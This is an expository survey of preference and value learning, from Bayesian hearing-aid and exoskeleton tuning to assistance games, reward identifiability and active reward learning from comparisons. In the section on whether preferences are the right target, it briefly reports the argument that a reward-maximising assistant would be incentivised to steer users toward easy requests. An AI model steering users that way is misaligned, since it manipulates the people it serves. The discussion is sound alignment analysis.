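The agent first has the person compare two random settings. Each later comparison is between the setting the person just preferred and a new one. To choose the new setting, the agent draws candidates from its posterior over θ, so each could plausibly be the person's ideal. It estimates how much information about θ each candidate's comparison with the preferred setting would provide, averaging over the unknown sensitivities, and picks the most informative candidate.

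Suppose a dial runs from 0 to 100 and the current winner is 30. The agent assigns a probability of 50% to the ideal being 30, 30% to it being 50 and 20% to it being 80. Its calculations also use the fact that the person picks the better setting 84% of the time when it is 10 points closer to the ideal than the other, and 98% when it is 20 points closer. Comparing 80 with 30 would provide 0.62 bits of information, and comparing 50 with 30 would provide 0.84, so the agent compares 50 with 30. If 50 wins, the probability that the ideal is 30 drops to 2%, and the agent next compares 50 with 80.

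Choosing challengers this way gives up some information. On the dial with eight positions, the most informative first question compared the two extremes, but an agent that draws challengers from its posterior soon stops proposing extremes. In return, people mostly hear settings that might suit them, and the agent depends less on its assumptions about how people judge very bad settings.

The exact posterior has no simple formula. After each answer, the agent draws samples from the posterior and replaces it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance, so it can discard the individual answers. Ignatenko and colleagues say that updating step by step also lets the agent follow preferences that change over time. But their update treats θ as constant, so once the posterior is narrow, it would take many contrary answers to move it.

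A tie counts as a win for the challenger, so a wearer who hears no difference still gives the agent an apparent preference to learn from.

The agent stops when the expected gain from the latest question, divided by the number of questions so far, is no greater than a small threshold δ. This rule gets easier to satisfy as the session goes on. If δ is 0.02 bits, the agent stops at the fifth question only if the expected gain is 0.1 bits or less, but at the 25th it stops if the gain is 0.5 bits or less. Since the expected gain from a comparison can't exceed 1 bit, the agent always stops by question 50, even if the person answers at random.

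### Simulated users and hearing-aid wearers

Ignatenko and colleagues ran the agent 100 times in two-parameter simulations, each time with a new random θ and 30 questions. The typical final error was below 3%. Agents that used Gaussian processes with three standard ways of choosing settings, including expected improvement, had final errors of 8 to 11%.

The simulated users all had cone-shaped preferences, and their answers contained exactly the kind of noise the agent assumed. The Gaussian process agents had to learn the shape from the answers, while the new agent started with the correct one. The comparison shows how much a correct assumption helps, but it cannot show that people's preferences are cone-shaped. Cox and de Vries's test with a bell-shaped function is better evidence on that point, although it covered only one dial.

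The first version of *On Sequential Bayesian Optimization with Pairwise Comparison* (2021) had only simulations. A later version added a trial in which hearing-impaired users compared pairs of sound samples, considering both comfort and how well they could understand speech. The agent adjusted 11 parameters for gains and noise suppression. Each person had three sessions, one each starting from a professional's settings, settings based on a hearing test the user had done alone, and random settings. No session took more than 24 comparisons. Starting from the professional's settings, Subject 1 needed 24 and Subject 2 needed 11.

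Ignatenko and colleagues mention only these two participants and do not say how many took part. All four researchers worked for GN, which sells hearing aids.

The researchers measured speech recognition by asking the users to repeat 50 nonsense sentences, which gave no context for guessing a missed word. They used different sentences before and after tuning.

| Starting settings | Gain in keywords recognised | Improvement in word error rate | Keywords recognised per sentence after tuning |
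|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 5% | 6% | 2.25 |
| Self-measured | 28% | 20% | 2.55 |
| Random | 25% | 14% | 2.27 |

Tuning improved random settings, as expected. More interestingly, all three sessions ended with better scores than the professional settings, with which users recognised 2.12 keywords per sentence. But the paper reports no significance tests, and the advantage over the professional settings was small in two of the three cases. If a listener's score varies by about one keyword from sentence to sentence, the difference between two sets of 50 sentences has a standard error of 0.2 keywords, so an improvement from 2.12 to 2.25 for one listener could easily be chance. Users may also have become better at repeating nonsense sentences with practice.

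### Two ways for uncertainty to fall

Remaining system uncertainty measures how much the agent expects the person's answers to reveal about θ, not how much entropy remains in θ. It can be low either because the agent already knows θ or because it has concluded that the person's answers carry no signal.

Suppose that θ is equally likely to be 20 or 80 and the agent asks the person which is better. If the agent estimates that the person answers correctly 99% of the time, the question provides 0.92 bits. If that estimate falls to 52%, the question provides about 0.001 bits. The agent still has a full bit of uncertainty about θ, but the next term in the average is almost zero, just as it would be if the agent had found the ideal setting.

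The agent can reach the second state because it learns the sensitivities along with θ. Ignatenko and colleagues point out that the model cannot distinguish noisy answers from low sensitivity. When a user repeatedly gives contradictory answers, the posterior moves towards small values of λ, where all settings have nearly the same utility and every question looks uninformative.

In one simulated run, remaining system uncertainty rose when the user became less consistent and settled when the answers became reliable again. The researchers took this as evidence that the measure can be used to monitor learning in practice. The run shows that the measure reacts to a temporary lapse, but not what happens when the inconsistency never ends, because the simulated user had a θ throughout.

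Reporting the entropy of θ and the estimated sensitivities would also help. The agent could finish with a few easy comparisons between its recommended setting and distant ones. Someone with a 95% chance of choosing the recommendation in each comparison has a 77% chance of choosing it in five out of five, compared with 3% for someone answering at random.

### Where did the other bits come from?

Locating the ideal setting of 11 dials, each to within 1% of its range, takes 11 × 6.64, or about 73 bits. Twenty-four comparisons can provide at most 24 bits, and the agent also has to learn 11 sensitivities from the same answers. So the trial cannot have located an arbitrary ideal setting with close to that precision.

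If the information is spread evenly over the dials, it narrows each one as follows:

| Wrong answers | Most bits from 24 answers | Share of each dial's range that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 22% |
| 10% | 12.7 | 45% |
| 20% | 6.7 | 66% |
| 25% | 4.5 | 75% |

The task in the simulation was much easier. Under the limit that Canal and colleagues derived, a typical error of 3% on each dial requires at least 6 bits of information for two dials, which 30 noisy answers can supply, and at least 33 bits for 11 dials.

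Some of the missing information could come from the prior. Most people with a given hearing loss probably need broadly similar gains, and a prior that reflected this would leave the agent much less to learn. The description of the trial does not include the agent's prior. Sessions that began from random settings took about as long as the others and led to similar speech scores, so the starting settings do not seem to have supplied the missing information.

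A more likely explanation is that users found a broad range of settings acceptable. Sessions in the trial ended when users were satisfied and could no longer hear a difference between the samples, not when the system's remaining uncertainty fell below a threshold. With 20% errors, 24 answers provide enough information to find a region that contains one in every 100 combinations. That would be enough if users accepted any setting within about two thirds of each dial's range. That is a wide tolerance, but listeners in Whitmer and colleagues' experiment often judged that quite large changes in high-frequency gain made no difference.

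A user's inability to hear a difference is weak evidence that the agent has found the right region, though. As the posterior narrows, the challengers become more similar to the winner, so any user will eventually stop hearing a difference, even if the posterior has narrowed around the wrong setting. A user saying they are satisfied is stronger evidence, but after 20 comparisons they may say so because they want to stop.

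The three sessions could have provided a better test. If one person's sessions had ended at nearly the same settings despite different starting points, that would have been good evidence for a definite θ. If the final settings were far apart but the person liked them equally, that would have meant the acceptable range was wide. If the person clearly preferred one of the three, the other two sessions would have stopped too soon. Ignatenko and colleagues report the speech scores for each starting point but not how close the final settings were to one another.

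### Comparisons in everyday use

The Gaussian process approach reached the market first. *Perception-Based Personalization of Hearing Aids Using Gaussian Processes and Active Learning* (Nielsen, Nielsen and Larsen, 2015) described a version of Nielsen's system. In 2018 Widex launched SoundSense Learn, a phone app based on this work. According to a Widex article in Hearing Review (2021), the app had by then helped users adjust their settings hundreds of thousands of times.

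Balling, Mølgaard and colleagues, who all worked for Widex or its parent company, published results from the app in *The Collaboration between Hearing Aid Users and Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Sound* (2021). The app adjusts only three gains, for bass, middle and treble, with 13 steps each, so identifying one of the 2,197 combinations takes about 11 bits. It asks at most 24 questions, and users indicate how strongly they prefer one sound to the other, which can provide more information than a plain choice. Even plain choices could in principle provide enough information if no more than about 12% were wrong, whereas the answers in the trial with 11 parameters could not.

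In tests of an early version with music, eight of ten participants reached settings that they significantly preferred to their usual ones in blind comparisons. For the other two, the system never converged. Balling and colleagues concluded that these participants' preferences "were not systematic" and that the system had no preference function to maximise. They may be right, but people who could not hear the differences would have given the same kind of answers. Either way, the failure to converge was useful. An agent that stopped as soon as it expected to learn little might have marked these two sessions complete.

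In two later laboratory studies, participants rated the sound quality of their personalised settings significantly higher than that of their usual ones. They rated listening comfort significantly higher in only one study, and speech clarity in neither. Ignatenko and colleagues reported better speech recognition, but they measured how many words people could repeat, and their agent had more settings to adjust.

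Not everyone who had the app wanted the feature. In a survey of 118 experienced Widex hearing aid users, 53 had tried it. Of those, more than 70% had noticed an improvement in at least one situation, and almost 80% would recommend it.

Balling and colleagues also plotted 20,000 programs that users saved in 2020. The settings were spread over the whole range but somewhat concentrated at the edges, where at least one gain was at its limit. The researchers took the spread as an important validation, because it suggests that preferences differ widely between people and situations. But random answers would also produce a wide spread. The programs at the edges may come from people who wanted a bigger change than the app allowed.

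A second analysis provides better evidence. The researchers pooled up to 32,000 comparisons for each activity, such as dining or watching television, and fitted a Gaussian process to each pool. They then drew 10,000 plausible utility functions from each model and found the best setting for each function. For transport, all the best settings formed one cluster, with the volume turned down and the bass reduced less than the rest. For television, the four largest clusters covered only 74% of the best settings. Random answers would not have produced such a clear result for transport. But because the model pooled everyone's answers, the result shows a shared wish for less noise while travelling and gives little evidence about whether each user has a stable ideal.

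The app can store a setting but cannot determine whether the same person would arrive at it again. Balling and colleagues leave it to future work to study where people reuse their programs and how satisfied they are with the programs in those situations.

### Other ways to reduce the number of questions

In a smaller study, *Rethinking Hearing Aids as Recommender Systems* (Pasta, Petersen and colleagues, 2019), participants adjusted three parameters one after another in daily life. In a blind comparison, six of seven preferred the settings learned this way to those from a standard clinical procedure based on questions and recorded sounds. If the two had been equally good, at least six would have preferred the learned settings by chance about 6% of the time.

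Another solution is to do most of the narrowing before the first question. Vyas, Brummet and colleagues (2021), in *Personalizing over-the-counter hearing aids using pairwise comparisons*, reduced a space with 24 dimensions to a small number of presets designed to suit most Americans with mild to moderate hearing loss. The learner then finds the best preset by having the user compare presets in pairs. With 16 presets, it would need to learn only 4 bits. The rest of the information comes from data on other people, so someone with unusual needs may find that no preset suits them.

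*Efficient Personalization of Amplification in Hearing Aids via Multi-band Bayesian Machine Learning* finds the best gain in each frequency band separately, then joins these gains into a curve. At 28 comparisons per band, ten bands would take 280 comparisons, far more than 24 but far fewer than a billion combinations. This reduction depends on the best gain in one band being independent of the gains in the others.

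Each answer can also provide more information. In *Feasibility of hearing aid gain self-adjustment using speech recognition*, Yun, Shen and Zhang (2022) gave listeners a single knob for adjusting six gains. The knob changed all six together in one procedure and one at a time in the other. Simulated listeners approached their ideal settings rapidly over the first 20 trials. A person who stops a knob at one of 32 distinguishable positions can provide up to 5 bits, while a comparison between two settings provides at most one. The amount they provide depends on how precisely they can hear which setting they prefer.

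Small trials with real listeners have continued. *Personalization of Hearing Aid Fitting Based on Adaptive Dynamic Range Optimization* (Ni, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2022) reports that ten people with hearing loss, on average, preferred settings that a program had learned from their preferences to the standard version of the same fitting method. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches for the Personalization of Amplification* describes another ten-person study, in which a learning program used comparisons to adjust how strongly the hearing aid compressed loud sounds in each band.

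### Learning how someone wants to walk

Exoskeletons, wearable robots that move a person's legs or help them walk, pose a similar problem. Few users have walked in one before, and they cannot describe the torque at their hips. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, argue that people can compare two ways of walking more easily and reliably than they can score them. Their algorithm, CoSpar, also lets users suggest improvements, such as a longer step. A suggestion can provide more information than a choice because it shows how to change the gait, but only if the user can tell what is wrong. In the experiments, CoSpar consistently found gait settings that users preferred.

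CoSpar handled at most two dimensions at once. Its successor, LineCoSpar, searches the space one line at a time, so it never has to model every combination of settings. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020) introduced it to study which features of a gait make users comfortable, so that engineers could design better gaits from the start. That would ease the shortage of bits, because each new user would have less to settle.

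Researchers still disagree about how much to use other people's preferences when tuning a device for one person. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses Gaussian processes that learn from one person during the session, rather than models trained on the preferences of many users, because data from many users are expensive to collect. Robotics researchers also use selected comparisons to learn what a robot should aim for, but in that work the person judges the robot's behaviour instead of feeling it in their own legs.

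*Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) has the best design for testing whether a preference lasts. Participants first walked for ten minutes with fixed assistance to learn what the device felt like. They then compared torque patterns 12 times, walking without assistance after each comparison while they told the experimenter which pattern they preferred. After a rest, they did another round of comparisons to check the pattern they had chosen. Someone who had improvised a preference in the first round would have a good chance of contradicting it in the second. Twelve answers can provide at most 12 bits, so this method too can find only a region of acceptable patterns.

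## 2016 to 2025: what answers and choices can reveal about values

The designer of a hearing aid decides in advance which settings can be adjusted, and the wearer judges the result. A machine that runs errands or helps write software has to infer its user's goals so that it can act on them, often from what the user does rather than from answers to questions. This is called value learning. Researchers usually represent the goals as a reward function, which gives a number to each thing that might happen, and the machine tries to maximise the total. Here θ specifies the reward function.

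The older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, takes a record of someone's actions and looks for a reward function that would make those actions sensible. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that if the person drinks coffee every morning, a machine that simply adopted this function would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the machine maximise the person's reward. A harder problem is that the technique assumes people act as they would if no machine were learning from them. Someone who wants the machine's help has a reason to teach it, and so may act differently.

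### A game with one payoff

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same environment. At each step t both see the state s, choose actions a^P and a^M, and receive the same reward. The person knows θ, and the machine starts with only a prior over it. Together they try to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, R(s_t, a^P_t, a^M_t;\theta)\Big],$$

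where γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. No rule tells the machine to learn or the person to teach. They do so because it raises the payoff they share.

In the paper's example, a person makes two office supplies, and then a machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the machine starts with all values of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person who considered only their own output would make two staples. The machine would then infer that they prefer staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, their own output is worth 0.02 less, but the machine makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, because a combined output of 51 of each is then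 worth more than 92 of either.

Teaching also provides more information. A person who considers only their own output almost always makes two of the same item, which gives the machine 1 bit. The teaching strategy uses all three possible actions and gives the machine 1.39 bits.

To infer θ correctly, the machine needs to account for the person's strategy. If the person chooses one paperclip and one staple, θ is between 0.446 and 0.554 if they are teaching, but exactly 0.5 if they are not. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that what a machine learns from an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done with a different θ. In an assistance game, this policy is the response model.

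Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person who steers a robot around a grid before the robot acts alone. Over 500 random reward functions, the robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after demonstrations that went straight to the best spot. Teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderate number of errors. The robot learns nothing from behaviour it expects to be random, but if it expects perfect behaviour, it cannot distinguish between reward functions with the same best route.

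### Act, ask or wait

Suppose that someone tells an assistant to free up space on a laptop, and the assistant finds a folder of old drafts. Deleting the folder is worth 10 units if the person no longer wants the drafts and −20 if they do. Leaving it alone is worth 0. Asking interrupts the person, which costs c. If p is the probability that they no longer want the drafts, and they always answer correctly, the expected values are

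$$\text{delete: } 30p-20, \qquad \text{ask: } 10p-c, \qquad \text{wait: } 0.$$

| p | Delete | Ask, if c = 2 | Ask, if c = 6 | Best if c = 2 | Best if c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −17 | −1 | −5 | Wait | Wait |
| 0.50 | −5 | 3 | −1 | Ask | Wait |
| 0.65 | −0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | Ask | Ask |
| 0.80 | 4 | 6 | 2 | Ask | Delete |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 3.5 | Delete | Delete |

If the penalty for asking a question is 2 units, the assistant should ask whenever p is between 0.2 and 0.9. If the penalty is 6, the range shrinks to 0.6 to 0.7, and if it is above about 6.7, the assistant should never ask.

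Uncertainty in bits does not determine whether the assistant should ask. The question yields 0.469 bits whether p is 0.1 or 0.9, but before subtracting the cost of asking, it is worth 1 unit at 0.1 and 2 units at 0.9. It is worth more at 0.9 because the assistant would otherwise risk deleting drafts that the person wants. Errors in the answer reduce the question's value. When p is 0.5, an answer that is always correct is worth 5 units, but one that is right only 80% of the time is worth 2.

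The assistant can also learn by waiting. If the person opens one of the drafts the next day, the assistant learns that they probably still want the drafts, without interrupting them to ask.

In this example the person knows whether they want the drafts. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) changed the game so that the person does not know their own reward function and has to learn it by experiencing rewards. If asked about the drafts, such a person would be guessing, so it might be better to let them look through the folder first. But even in this version the person has a fixed reward function to discover.

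### Learning first or learning along the way

The main alternative to assistance is to learn a reward function first and then optimise it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this as an assistance game in two phases, and proved that after the learning phase, the machine should maximise reward for the average θ in its posterior. In the drafts example, a machine with p = 0.8 would therefore delete the folder for an expected 4 units, even if it could have gained 6 by asking.

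An assistance game lets the machine learn while it works. According to *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that if the person's policy is fixed, finding the machine's best policy amounts to solving a partially observable Markov decision process. Boutilier had used the same kind of model for interviews, but there the machine could only ask questions or make a final recommendation. In an assistance game, a builder's assistant can dig the foundation before it knows what decorations the owner wants, and ask about them only if the work reaches that stage.

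Learning first takes much less computation and lets engineers examine the reward function before a machine acts on it. But the results depend on how much the machine learns before it takes over. In simulations for *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), an assistant that advised users did significantly better than methods that first elicited a reward function and then automated the decisions. It did even better when it inferred the users' biases and accounted for them.

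### A game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan of the house. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, and each player can move, place a block or break one. An action earns one point if it brings the grid closer to the plan and loses one point if it takes the grid further away.

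If all these goals were equally likely, identifying one would take about 1,330 bits. But houses have walls, roofs and repeated patterns, so the assistant can guess much of a house from the first few blocks.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this task. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. One neural network estimates which block belongs at each position, predicts the person's next action, suggests moves and estimates future reward. A search procedure uses these outputs to simulate what could happen next and choose a move.

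Training the assistant required a model of how people build. Models that assumed people maximise reward, with or without noise, predicted real players' actions badly and built much too fast. Models that only imitated recordings of five people predicted actions well but built too slowly. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with planning. On average, this simulated person took 245 actions to complete 90% of a house when working alone. With AssistanceZero, it took 179 actions to complete 93%, and the assistant built about a quarter of the house. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper saved only about four actions.

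Sixteen people then tried the assistants. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it broke the other wrong ones too.

The experiment did not include reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train chat assistants, because the researchers found it hard to apply to this game. Every participant also had a plan to follow, which, like the target images in Brochu's experiment, ensured that a θ existed and that the person knew it. The results therefore show that a machine can infer a very complicated goal from actions, but not what happens when people design the house as they build it.

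*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that a person and an assistant play repeatedly.

### Opposite goals, same behaviour

To infer goals from behaviour, a machine has to assume something about how people turn goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They described a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

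Suppose that someone always picks tea over coffee. Two descriptions fit:

$$\begin{aligned}
(p,\,R)&:\ \text{pick the highest reward};\quad R(\text{tea})=1,\ R(\text{coffee})=0\\
(-p,\,-R)&:\ \text{pick the lowest reward};\quad -R(\text{tea})=-1,\ -R(\text{coffee})=0
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose one person likes tea and picks what they like most, while another dislikes tea and always picks what they like least. If they behave identically in every situation, an observer who knew everything they would do still could not tell which of them likes tea. More generally, any reward function can fit any behaviour, given a suitable planner, meaning a rule that turns rewards into behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits if the planner ignores rewards and always produces the observed behaviour.

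Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough to identify their reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner p and the reward function R. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two minus signs, so the two pairs are about equally simple. The planner that ignores rewards is simpler than any realistic account of a person, because it needs only a description of the behaviour. A realistic account also has to specify how strongly the person responds to each bias, such as how much an arbitrary number changes the price they would pay for a keyboard. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem.

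Armstrong and Mindermann also imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think that Bob's cards are probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the only hand that beats hers. Her call fits both explanations. In practice, one could tell them apart by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but only by assuming that she then acts on what she wants.

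The same problem affects answers to questions. If the logistic model includes a reliability parameter β, the probability of choosing A over B depends only on β(u(A) − u(B)), so changing the sign of both β and u leaves every probability the same. Preference elicitation avoids this by assuming that β is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they prefer. This assumption is almost always reasonable, but the answers alone cannot confirm it.

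Biases that depend on the context are more troublesome. If a person's answers reflect u plus a contextual effect δ, the learner observes only the sum. It can treat a liking for the right-most stockings as a bias only by assuming that shoppers do not care about position. Few people would dispute that assumption, but when someone chooses the safe bet and puts a higher price on the risky one, it is much less obvious which answer is biased.

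Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they define what counts as a mistake. People routinely agree about what others want, so they must share many of these assumptions, and a machine could use them too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests assuming that people use their limited time and attention sensibly. A hurried choice would then be weaker evidence of what someone wants than a careful one, and a planner that always picks the worst option would be very unlikely. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a similar idea and thought it extremely difficult in practice.

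### What different data can tell apart

Even if the planner is known, several reward functions may fit the data equally well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which ones remain possible with unlimited data. Their results apply to rewards that depend on the current state, the action and the next state.

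| Unlimited data of this kind | What stays unknown |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Everything that does not affect which actions are best |
| Demonstrations with logistic errors | How an action's average reward divides among its chance outcomes; bonuses that cancel out; rewards for anything that cannot be reached |
| Comparisons of complete courses of events, with logistic errors | Some bonuses that cancel out; rewards for anything that cannot be reached |
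| Comparisons of fragments of any length, with logistic errors | Only rewards for impossible events |
| Comparisons of fragments, without errors | Always the scale of the rewards, and in some environments nearly everything except their order |

The bonuses that cancel out add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount and Φ is any function that gives each state a number. Each move adds the new state's discounted number and subtracts the old state's number. Over a complete course of events, everything cancels except −Φ of the starting state. The total rewards of two courses of events with the same start therefore change by the same amount, so comparing them cannot reveal the bonus. The bonus also doesn't change which behaviour is best, so this ambiguity does no harm.

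Comparisons can reveal more about a person's utilities when the person sometimes makes errors. Suppose a person ranks three outcomes A, B, C, and the machine must choose between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. B is better if the person's utilities are 3, 2 and 0, but the coin toss is better if they are 3, 1 and 0. A person who never makes errors gives the same answers when comparing the outcomes in both cases. Under the logistic model, they choose A over B 73% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, so enough repetitions reveal the difference. This works only if errors depend on the gap in utility as the model assumes. Asking about the gamble directly, as in the standard gamble, is safer.

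Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what the machine will do. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data are sufficient for choosing the best behaviour in the environment the data came from. Error-free comparisons are an exception, for the reason given in the example.

Using the learned reward function in a new environment is much riskier. Suppose that a taxi route passes a park half the time and a river half the time, and a passenger's demonstrations show that the route is worth 5 on average. The park might be worth 10 and the river 0, or the other way round. If the taxi later always passes the river, the route could be worth 0 or 10. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the new environment's probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward function that fits the demonstrations could give an action any average reward. Asking the passenger "park or river?" would settle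 the taxi case. More generally, combining two kinds of data with different ambiguities leaves less unknown than using either alone.

### When every question leaves the same doubt

A learner that chooses its questions well reduces its uncertainty faster, but it cannot distinguish between two hypotheses that predict the same answers. Suppose that θ₁ and θ₂ give every answer y the same probability for every available query q. By Bayes' rule,

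$$\frac{p(\theta_1\mid \text{answers})}{p(\theta_2\mid \text{answers})}=\frac{p(\theta_1)}{p(\theta_2)}\prod_i\frac{P(y_i\mid\theta_1,q_i)}{P(y_i\mid\theta_2,q_i)}=\frac{p(\theta_1)}{p(\theta_2)},$$

because every factor in the product equals 1. The odds never move from where the prior put them, however the learner chooses its questions. Every available query has an expected information gain of zero about which of the two is true.

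In the tea drinker example, suppose the learner thinks the person is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee, and equally likely to choose what they prefer or the opposite. That makes four hypotheses and 2 bits of uncertainty. If the person picks tea, either they prefer tea and choose what they prefer, or they prefer coffee and choose the opposite. One bit of uncertainty remains, and seeing them pick tea a thousand more times will not reduce it. If the learner instead starts with only a 1% probability that the person chooses the opposite, it becomes 99% sure that they prefer tea after one choice. It is still 99% sure after a thousand, and nearly all of that confidence comes from its initial assumption about how the person chooses.

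An assumption can also make a new question useful. Suppose everyone would rather have $10 than nothing, and people who choose the opposite of what they want do so consistently. Offering the person $10 then shows whether they choose what they want or the opposite, so their choice of tea reveals their preference. Either assumption could be false, which can make the learner confident in the wrong θ. Skalse and colleagues note that real people rarely fit the models of behaviour that reward learning relies on.

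Learners can at least account for the remaining ambiguity when choosing what data to collect. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes choosing the kind of feedback that would most reduce the possible error in the machine's final result, assuming the feedback yields the least helpful data it could. In the taxi example, this would favour a comparison between the park and the river over more demonstrations of the same route.

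### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that satisfying a person's preferences is the wrong goal for a machine, even if it could identify them. A preference only ranks one option above another. People construct preferences from reasons and values such as honesty, health or beauty, and without information about those reasons, a machine cannot determine how a preference should extend to a new case. In their account, a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs these standards against one another where possible, and then decides. A utility function represents only the result of the weighing.

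Sometimes people cannot weigh two options against each other. Their example is a choice between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither and yet not find them equally good. The logistic model would assign the two countries equal utility and predict that this person chooses each half the time. A small improvement to one country should then make the person choose it more often, 73% of the time if it adds 1 unit of utility. Someone who reliably prefers the improved country to its original version, but still cannot decide between it and the other country, does not fit any single utility function of this kind. A learner can detect this only if it asks about the improvement.

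Preferences also vary with context and change over time. A person may come to want less because little is available, or want more of something addictive, and then it is unclear which preferences a machine should serve. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a machine rewarded for satisfying each request, and built to maximize its total reward over many requests, would have an incentive to steer its user towards requests that are easy to satisfy.

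They argue that an assistant should instead meet standards for a good assistant, which society should decide. They suggest that a good assistant does not act as though it were certain what a person wants, leaves hard choices to that person, lets their values develop without manipulating them, and respects other people. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) builds on this critique and objects that methods for training language models treat preferences as static and the same for everyone. Most of the 94 papers on value alignment that it reviews leave values undefined and use preferences as a stand-in.

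Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that the objection matters much less for narrow tasks. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they are usually willing to trade quality against cost, and a reward function can describe these trade-offs well enough. Tuning a hearing aid is probably also a narrow task. The objection is stronger for an assistant that helps with many parts of someone's life over many years.

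Another reply is that machines should aim for what people would want if they were better informed. This suits the person in Chan and colleagues' game, who is still finding out what they like, and the shopper who has not yet slept on the medium pillow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider it only a partial solution, because some changes in values do not come from better information, and in those cases neither the old values nor the new ones are better informed.

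The machine in an assistance game is already uncertain about what the person wants, which is the first thing Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask of a good assistant. But its prior usually contains only complete reward functions. If it gives each possible ranking of the two countries equal probability, it will keep trying to find the right one, even though the person may have no ranking.

Elicitation is still needed when the target changes. A good assistant has to find out what each user wants, and its developers have to learn from people what good assistance is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people who rate the output of language models already do something like this, since they usually judge how helpful or truthful a response is, not how much they would enjoy it. Their answers may still depend on the wording of the question or the order of the options. But two raters who want different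 things for themselves can agree on which response is more truthful, and a learner can treat their answers as evidence about truthfulness without assuming that they share a θ for everything else.

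## 2017 to 2026: learning reward functions from selected comparisons

In reward learning from comparisons, a person sees two examples of behaviour, such as two paths of a robot arm or two replies from a chatbot, and picks the better one. The learner then fits a reward function that makes the person's choices likely. Many reward functions can fit the same choices, so a developer has to select carefully which behaviours people compare.

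For robots, the reward function is often a weighted sum of features, like the utility function in conjoint analysis. Let A and B be two trajectories, meaning complete courses of movement, and let Φₖ(A) be the amount of feature k in A. Then

$$R(A;\theta)=\sum_k \theta_k\,\Phi_k(A),$$

and the logistic response model turns differences in R into probabilities of choice.

Suppose a passenger's weights are 0.5 for speed and 1.5 for distance from other cars. If drive A is two units faster than drive B but passes one unit closer to other cars, A's reward is 0.5 lower than B's, and the passenger picks A 38% of the time.

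### Cutting away reward functions

People often cannot demonstrate how a robot arm with many joints should move, and they find it hard to score a movement with a number. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, therefore asked people to compare pairs of trajectories. Their program had to create each pair itself, whereas a market researcher can pick options from a list of products. The trajectories were continuous, and a simulated car had to be able to drive them among other moving agents. In simulated driving, the program found the reward function faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not create new trajectories.

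The program looked for the pair that would, on average, remove the most volume from the space of possible weights. Each answer multiplies the probability of every θ by the probability that θ gave to that answer. Before the learner rescales the results to add up to 1, their total has fallen from 1 to P(y), the probability of the answer y. The answer has therefore removed 1 − P(y), and the average over both answers is

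$$\sum_y P(y)\,\big(1-P(y)\big)=1-P(A)^2-P(B)^2 ,$$

where P(A) and P(B) are the learner's own predictions. The largest possible value is one half, which the learner reaches whenever it considers both answers equally likely.

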